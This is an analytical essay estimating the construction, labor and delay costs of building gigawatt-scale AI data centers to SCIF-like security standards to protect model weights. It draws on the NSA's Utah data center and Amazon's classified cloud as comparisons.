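Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate by Foxconn's chairman. He expects up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion in total, which leaves about $15 billion of the $47 billion for everything else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives similar estimates of $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for other costs per gigawatt of server power. Other estimates differ more. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), the brokerage Bernstein calculated $35 billion, while Nvidia had estimated $50 to $60 billion.

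Floor area can be estimated from Abilene, where six buildings of 474,000 square feet each provide 618 megawatts. At that density, a gigawatt needs about 4.6 million square feet, or 9.7 buildings. If the non-computing cost is $14 billion, an ordinary AI data center costs about $3,000 per square foot excluding chips, three times the top SCIF price. Most of that money goes to power and cooling equipment, so even expensive walls would be a modest part of the total.

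It is less clear how much of the floor space is data halls. At 50 square feet per rack, Foxconn's 3,557 racks would fit in less than 200,000 square feet. If halls took up half of each Abilene-style building, they would cover 2.3 million square feet. The estimate assumes 1 million square feet, which is closer to the low figure but leaves plenty of room for aisles, networking and cooling units.

The smallest scope covers only the rooms that hold the model's weights, assumed here to total 50,000 square feet, or about two halls. These rooms would contain stored copies of the model, the encryption keys and a limited number of chips. This works only if the weights stay there. On a campus that trains a frontier model, nearly all the halls would count as weight rooms.

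The labor estimate is also based on Abilene, where the first two buildings had taken 2.75 million hours of work by May 2025, some months before either was ready. Scaling that to 9.7 buildings gives 13 million hours, and adding another half for the remaining work gives about 20 million. That would keep 5,000 people busy for two years, which is in line with the crew sizes reported at Abilene. Of those estimated hours, 8 million are for the data halls and 400,000 are for the weight rooms.

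There is no good public figure for how much more a developer would have to pay tradespeople who undergo extra vetting. *The State of Construction Hiring in 2026*, by CS Recruiters, a recruiting firm with an interest in high salaries, says data center electricians earn $200,000 to $280,000 a year in the busiest markets. That is $100 to $140 an hour for a 2,000-hour year, though many probably work longer. A premium of $10 to $50 an hour is an assumption, equal to 10 to 50 percent of the $100 wage.

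### What a month is worth

Delay is the best-studied of the three terms because every data center developer worries about it. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled a 100-megawatt US site worth roughly $10 billion over its life. A three-month delay reduced that value by $178 million and a one-year delay by $543 million, more than the $441 million lost when the price of electricity doubled. Multiplying by ten for a gigawatt site gives $450 million to $590 million per month of delay, or roughly $500 million. This estimate is crude because costs don't scale exactly with size, and the researchers describe their conclusions as tentative.

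Their figure applies mainly to delays before the chips arrive. The cost changes a great deal once the chips are in the building, and a simple calculation shows why. Epoch AI converts the price of equipment into a yearly cost with a "capital recovery factor", the share of the purchase price that an owner must earn back each year to recover the money with a return before the equipment wears out. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networking, which age quickly, and 0.13 for the building and its plant. The monthly cost of an idle site is then

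(0.13 × facility cost + 0.24 × chip and server cost) / 12

With $14 billion spent on the facility and no chips delivered, this is about $150 million a month. The figure is lower earlier in the job, when the developer has spent only part of the $14 billion. It rises to about $750 million once $30 billion of computing hardware has arrived. Epoch AI's estimate of total annual cost, including electricity, comes to about $710 million a month, so the calculation is roughly right.

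The owner also loses income. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, or nearly $2 billion for a gigawatt. If a delay comes early, the developer can in principle order its chips later and still use them for their full working lives. Chips that are already sitting in a finished hall age without earning anything. By the time the hall opens, the months when they would have earned the most have passed, and competitors may have newer chips.

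The difference between early and late delays matters less if chip delivery dates are fixed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that operators may sign longer contracts with chip designers, in which case the chips would arrive on schedule and sit in a warehouse if the building was late. A delay in the concrete work would then cost about as much as a delay in the final inspection. Projects that borrow in advance have a similar problem, because interest builds up from the start.

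### The results

The months of delay are the estimate's least supported inputs, because nobody has published a measurement of how long SCIF-style inspections, design approvals and vetting would hold up an AI data center. The estimate assumes a delay of 3 to 12 months for applying the rules to the whole campus, 2 to 6 months for the data halls, and 0 to 2 months for the weight rooms. It also assumes the developer approves its own building, as the SL5 draft allows.

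| Scope | Secure floor area | Construction | Labor | Delay | Total | Share of a $47 billion campus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 4.6 million sq ft | $1.6–4.6 billion | $0.2–1.0 billion | $1.5–6.0 billion | $3.3–11.6 billion | 7–25% |
| Data halls only | 1 million sq ft | $0.35–1.0 billion | $0.08–0.4 billion | $1.0–3.0 billion | $1.4–4.4 billion | 3–9% |
| Weight rooms only | 50,000 sq ft | $18–50 million | $4–20 million | $0–1.0 billion | $0.02–1.1 billion | Up to about 2% |

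The labor term is the smallest in nearly every case. It double-counts some labor costs, because the trade prices per square foot already include the wages of the people who built those rooms.

Whether delay or materials cost more depends on how much of the campus the developer secures. The next table shows how long a delay would have to last to cost as much as the secure construction, if a month of delay costs $150 million (a finished building waiting for chips), $500 million (the figure used above) or $2 billion (lost revenue with the chips in place).

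| Scope | Month worth $150 million | Month worth $500 million | Month worth $2 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 11 to 31 months | 3 to 9 months | 3½ to 10 weeks |
| Data halls only | 2 to 7 months | 3 weeks to 2 months | 5 days to 2 weeks |
| Weight rooms only | 4 to 10 days | 1 to 3 days | Less than a day |

If the developer treats the whole campus like a SCIF, materials and delay matter about equally. For the rooms that hold the model weights, the cost of the walls hardly matters, because a developer could pay double for them and still save money overall if that saved a week.

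The delay may also reduce the country's or the company's lead, a loss that doesn't appear in the accounts. Assuming a six-month lead, as before, careful construction alone justified a delay of just over two weeks while the network remained an easy way in. Only the weight-room scope has a good chance of staying within that limit.

Requiring government accreditation would change the totals more than any other assumption. Plante Moran estimates that accreditation takes 6 to 18 months, on top of planning and construction. If a finished campus had to wait a year for approval with its chips installed, the idle equipment alone would cost about $9 billion. An accrediting official could avoid much of this delay by working alongside the builders, but the risk of delay gives companies a very strong reason to prefer approving their own buildings.

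### Can a developer find the workers?

The wage premium may be small, but finding enough suitable people could cause delay. Plante Moran writes that everyone who works on a SCIF must be a US citizen, which is stricter than the government's rules for domestic sites. A private developer can't obtain clearances for its crews, but clearance times are a useful guide to how long thorough vetting takes.

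According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, an initial clearance for a contractor's employee now takes an average of 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret. More than half of that time is spent deciding the case after the investigation, which takes 126 days for Top Secret and 117 for Secret. The site cautions against comparing these averages with older figures, which covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases. On that older measure, the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees government vetting, gives 60 days for a Top Secret investigation alone and 40 for a Secret one. The backlog of investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 a few months later.

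If work stopped for 197 days while a whole crew waited for approval, the delay would cost about $3.2 billion at $500 million a month. The highest wage premium in the estimate is $1 billion for the entire campus. A sensible developer would start vetting the data-hall electricians during foundation work.

The government already staggers its own background checks. About 80 percent of the workers it vets start on a preliminary decision, after a review of their forms, fingerprints and some quick database checks, according to the Performance Accountability Council, which has incomplete data from agencies. A builder could likewise let people work on ordinary areas after quick checks and finish the full checks before they enter a secure hall. The main risk is that someone hides something in the shell before their full check is finished, so inspectors would still have to examine the shell.

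Background checks would be a minor cost. *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, a job board's blog post, gives the government's 2026 fee for a Top Secret investigation as $5,890 to $6,240. At that price, vetting Abilene's daily workforce of 7,000 would cost about $42 million. Turnover could double or triple that total, but it would still be a fairly minor cost.

Nobody seems to publish a count of cleared tradespeople. ClearanceJobs reports roughly 984,000 industry enrollments in the government's continuous vetting program, but that total includes engineers, analysts and office staff as well as electricians. Developers would also be hiring in a very tight labor market. ABC Carolinas' *Construction Industry Labor Shortage* cites a builders' association forecast that the construction industry needs 349,000 net new workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027.

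The secure construction would add to that demand. Fortune (2026) reports the association's rule of thumb that every extra $1 billion of construction spending requires 3,450 more workers. At that rate, the $1.6 to $4.6 billion of extra construction in the whole-campus scope would require about 5,500 to 16,000 more workers. Fortune adds that the government's immigration crackdown has largely cut off one of the industry's traditional sources of labor. A citizens-only rule for the site would further reduce the supply of workers.

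Watchers may be even scarcer than electricians. The Army Corps' bulletin uses observation levels of 9, 12.5 and 25 percent, depending on the threat. It doesn't define these percentages, but if they mean watchers per hundred workers, a crew of 5,000 would need 450 at the lowest level and 1,250 at the highest. Paying 450 people $200,000 a year for two years would cost $180 million, which is affordable. Recruiting 450 people who know both building work and surveillance would be harder, especially with many other campuses needing them too.

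### The NSA's data center in Utah

The National Security Agency's data center at Camp Williams, Utah, is the best public test of these numbers because an intelligence agency built it for its own secret work. According to Data Center Dynamics, the original plan was a two-phase, $1.6 billion project. Congress approved $800 million for the first phase in the 2010 budget, and the agency expected to finish that phase by March 2013. A 2011 military construction list, in a file from the Hawaii Department of Health (2022), shows a second installment of $398 million. Together, the two sums come to about $1.2 billion, which matches the contract in Nextgov's *Army awards $1.2 billion contract for NSA data center in Utah* (2010).

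NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011) records that builders broke ground on January 6, 2011. Senator Orrin Hatch predicted 5,000 to 10,000 jobs during construction and development. The agency's budget request, copied onto an internet forum as *NSA Military Construction, Utah Datacenter FY 2010 Budget Estimates*, included a separate visitor control center for construction workers. It also called for physical and technical security at the building site but gave no details.

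The first of the four data center units was due to open in October 2012, but repeated electrical failures delayed it by about a year. The Register's *NSA data centre launch delayed as power surges 'melt metal, zap racks'* (2013) described ten electrical explosions between August 2012 and September 2013, based on documents that the Wall Street Journal had seen. Contractors hired more than 30 independent experts, who ran 160 tests over 50,000 hours without establishing the cause.

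Army engineers blamed efforts to "fast-track" the project, which they reported had bypassed the usual quality controls in design and construction and left no clear plans of the electrical system. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that vetting or wall inspections caused the delay. If anything, Utah supports finishing the drawings first, which the SCIF rules require and fast-track builders try to avoid. A month is cheapest to spend at the drawing stage, and Utah lost its year at the end of the project. At today's value of a month, a year's delay to its 65 megawatts would cost about $390 million, more than a quarter of the price of the buildings.

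The contractors included DPR Construction, which also manages the schedule at Abilene. So at least one firm building for OpenAI has built for the NSA, though its staff may have changed since.

By October 2013 The Register put the cost of the NSA's Utah Data Center at $1.4 billion, excluding the computers, and Deseret News' *Engineers completing final inspections of NSA's Utah Data Center* (2013) put it at $1.5 billion. These figures are 17 to 25 percent above the 2010 contract but below the original two-phase budget. They may not cover the same work, so the size of any overrun is uncertain.

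The NSA's Utah data center also suggests that the estimate's construction cost is too high. Nextgov lists 100,000 square feet for servers, 900,000 for technical support and offices, and 500,000 for support facilities such as the substation. Adding $1,000 of security per square foot across all 1.5 million would cost $1.5 billion, as much as the whole project. Prices have risen since 2013, and the NSA may not have built all of the space to SCIF standards. Still, the extra cost for a large site seems more likely to be near the bottom of the trade range, so delay would matter more than construction cost even when the developer secures everything.

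The Utah facility cost about $21.5 million per megawatt, excluding computers, compared with Epoch AI's figure of about $14 million for a modern commercial site. The difference of roughly 50 percent is not a reliable measure of the security premium, because Utah had nine times as much technical and office space as server space, a far higher ratio than an AI campus has.

### Amazon's classified cloud

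On November 24, 2025, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and high-performance computing for the US government. It said this would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, with work starting in 2026. A cloud region is a group of data centers that a provider runs as one unit, and GovCloud is Amazon's region for mostly unclassified government work.

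The sum comes to about $38 billion per gigawatt, a little more than Bernstein's estimate for a commercial campus and well below Foxconn's. This is only weak evidence that classified work carries no large premium, because "up to $50 billion" is a ceiling on a spending plan and Amazon did not say how much of the capacity would go to each region. If most of it went to GovCloud, the figure would be a poor guide to the price of Top Secret buildings. Amazon might also be counting power differently from the analysts.

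MeriTalk noted that Amazon gave no locations and no detailed construction schedule, so delays will be hard to see from outside. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) describes the existing government sites as dedicated facilities, separate from commercial projects, with rules on employees' nationality. Microsoft also sells Secret and Top Secret cloud regions. No construction budget or schedule appears to be public for Microsoft's regions or for the classified regions Amazon already runs.

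Even without prices, these projects show that large cloud companies can build to government rules when a customer pays. Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts of capacity would be about twenty times that of the Utah data center. If Amazon's project opens on a normal commercial schedule, the delay assumptions above will look too high.

### Ways to reduce the penalty

Securing a smaller area saves the most, as the first table shows, but the developer must choose the area before the design is final. Small SCIFs cost more per square foot. Strategic Solutions Unlimited, which sells SCIF construction, says some costs are the same whatever the room's size, such as the shielded front door, the alarm system and project management. The Army Corps' percentages follow the same pattern, adding 60 percent to construction costs below 5,000 square feet and 30 percent above 50,000. This could push the price of the weight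 rooms to $1,000 per square foot or more, which would still total only about $50 million.

A developer can also keep the secure rooms from delaying the rest of the building. Crews could build the ordinary shell while specialists finish the drawings for the secure halls and order their parts. Bryan Construction's *How to Build a SCIF* warns that acoustic doors and power filters can take up to a year to arrive. Ordering them at the start of a two-year job need not delay construction, but filters ordered when the walls go up could arrive after the halls are otherwise finished.

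Opening the campus one building at a time also reduces the cost of delay. The estimate of $500 million a month applies when the whole gigawatt is late. If only one building of about 100 megawatts is late, each month of delay costs roughly $50 million. The company could put less valuable work in the ordinary buildings first and move its best model into the secure one when it is ready. The drawback is that construction would continue around running machines for longer, as it already does at Abilene.

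Factory-made secure rooms might save time, and Plante Moran recommends considering them for that reason. *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* (Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Department of War plan, announced on September 3, 2026, to deploy about 50 mobile SCIFs around the country. The announcement included no prices, and it isn't clear whether companies will have to pay to use them. The SCIFs are workspaces for people, so a lab could use similar units for researchers with access to model weights, but they couldn't house thousands of racks that each weigh more than a ton and need liquid cooling.

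Shielded racks come closer to meeting the SL5 draft's requirements. There is no public price for a rack that meets the draft's 100-decibel requirement and can cool AI servers, so any figure is a guess. If the shielding added $100,000 to each rack, the total for 3,557 racks would be $356 million, about 1 percent of what the racks cost and about the same as the lowest estimate for securing the halls. A factory could test each rack before shipping it, and the developer could wait until late in the project to decide whether to use them.

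Deciding that late is also risky, because racks arrive when delay costs the most. Once the chips are on site, a month's delay costs at least $750 million, or more than $200,000 per rack. A three-week delay by a supplier of shielded racks would probably erase the saving over shielded walls.

### Building it in or adding it later

Developers who don't want to pay now could leave room for later work by setting the racks back from the walls, leaving space for filters in the electrical rooms and making the vent openings large enough for honeycomb inserts. Most of this is cheap. If the 1 million square feet of data halls consisted of 39 square halls, each would measure about 160 feet on a side. Adding a three-foot gap around the edge of every hall would take about 76,000 more square feet. At an assumed $500 per square foot for plain space without its own power or cooling, the gaps would cost about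 $38 million for the whole campus. Closing a single hall for one month to make the change later would lose about $50 million in revenue.

Whether to do more than that at the start depends on how likely the developer is to need it. Suppose that securing the halls costs $500 million in construction and takes two months, whether it happens before or after the chips arrive. Doing the work before they arrive costs $1.5 billion in total, including $1 billion for the delay. If the developer waits until afterward, the idle halls cost $1.5 billion to $4 billion, which brings the total to between $2 billion and $4.5 billion, plus the cost of tearing out finished work. Building the security in is then the better choice if the chance of needing it is above a threshold between one in three and three in four, depending on the cost of the idle halls. A lab that expects to need SL5 protection by 2029 should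 build it in, but a company that rents out chips for running older models probably shouldn't.

Published claims about retrofits are much stronger than the evidence for them. Stolley and colleagues write that retrofitting a SCIF may cost more than rebuilding it, but they give no figures. Area Development says that some SCIFs will have to be stripped to a bare shell to meet expected shielding rules. Bryan Construction, which sells upgrades, calls upgrading an excellent option for many rooms. All three either make money from SCIF owners or write for people who do, and all three are discussing offices. The Harris brothers' warning about stranded data centers is more relevant, but it relies on preliminary work by unnamed teams. Nobody has published before-and-after costs for retrofitting an AI hall.

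A retrofit would also cost less than the calculation assumes if it were done while the operator was replacing chips and servers. Operators do this every three to six years, according to estimates that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, and the hall has to be at least partly empty during the work. An owner who had left the gaps and the space for filters could add shielding then and lose perhaps a few weeks. The first wave of chips at Abilene, installed in 2025, would be due for replacement between 2028 and 2031.
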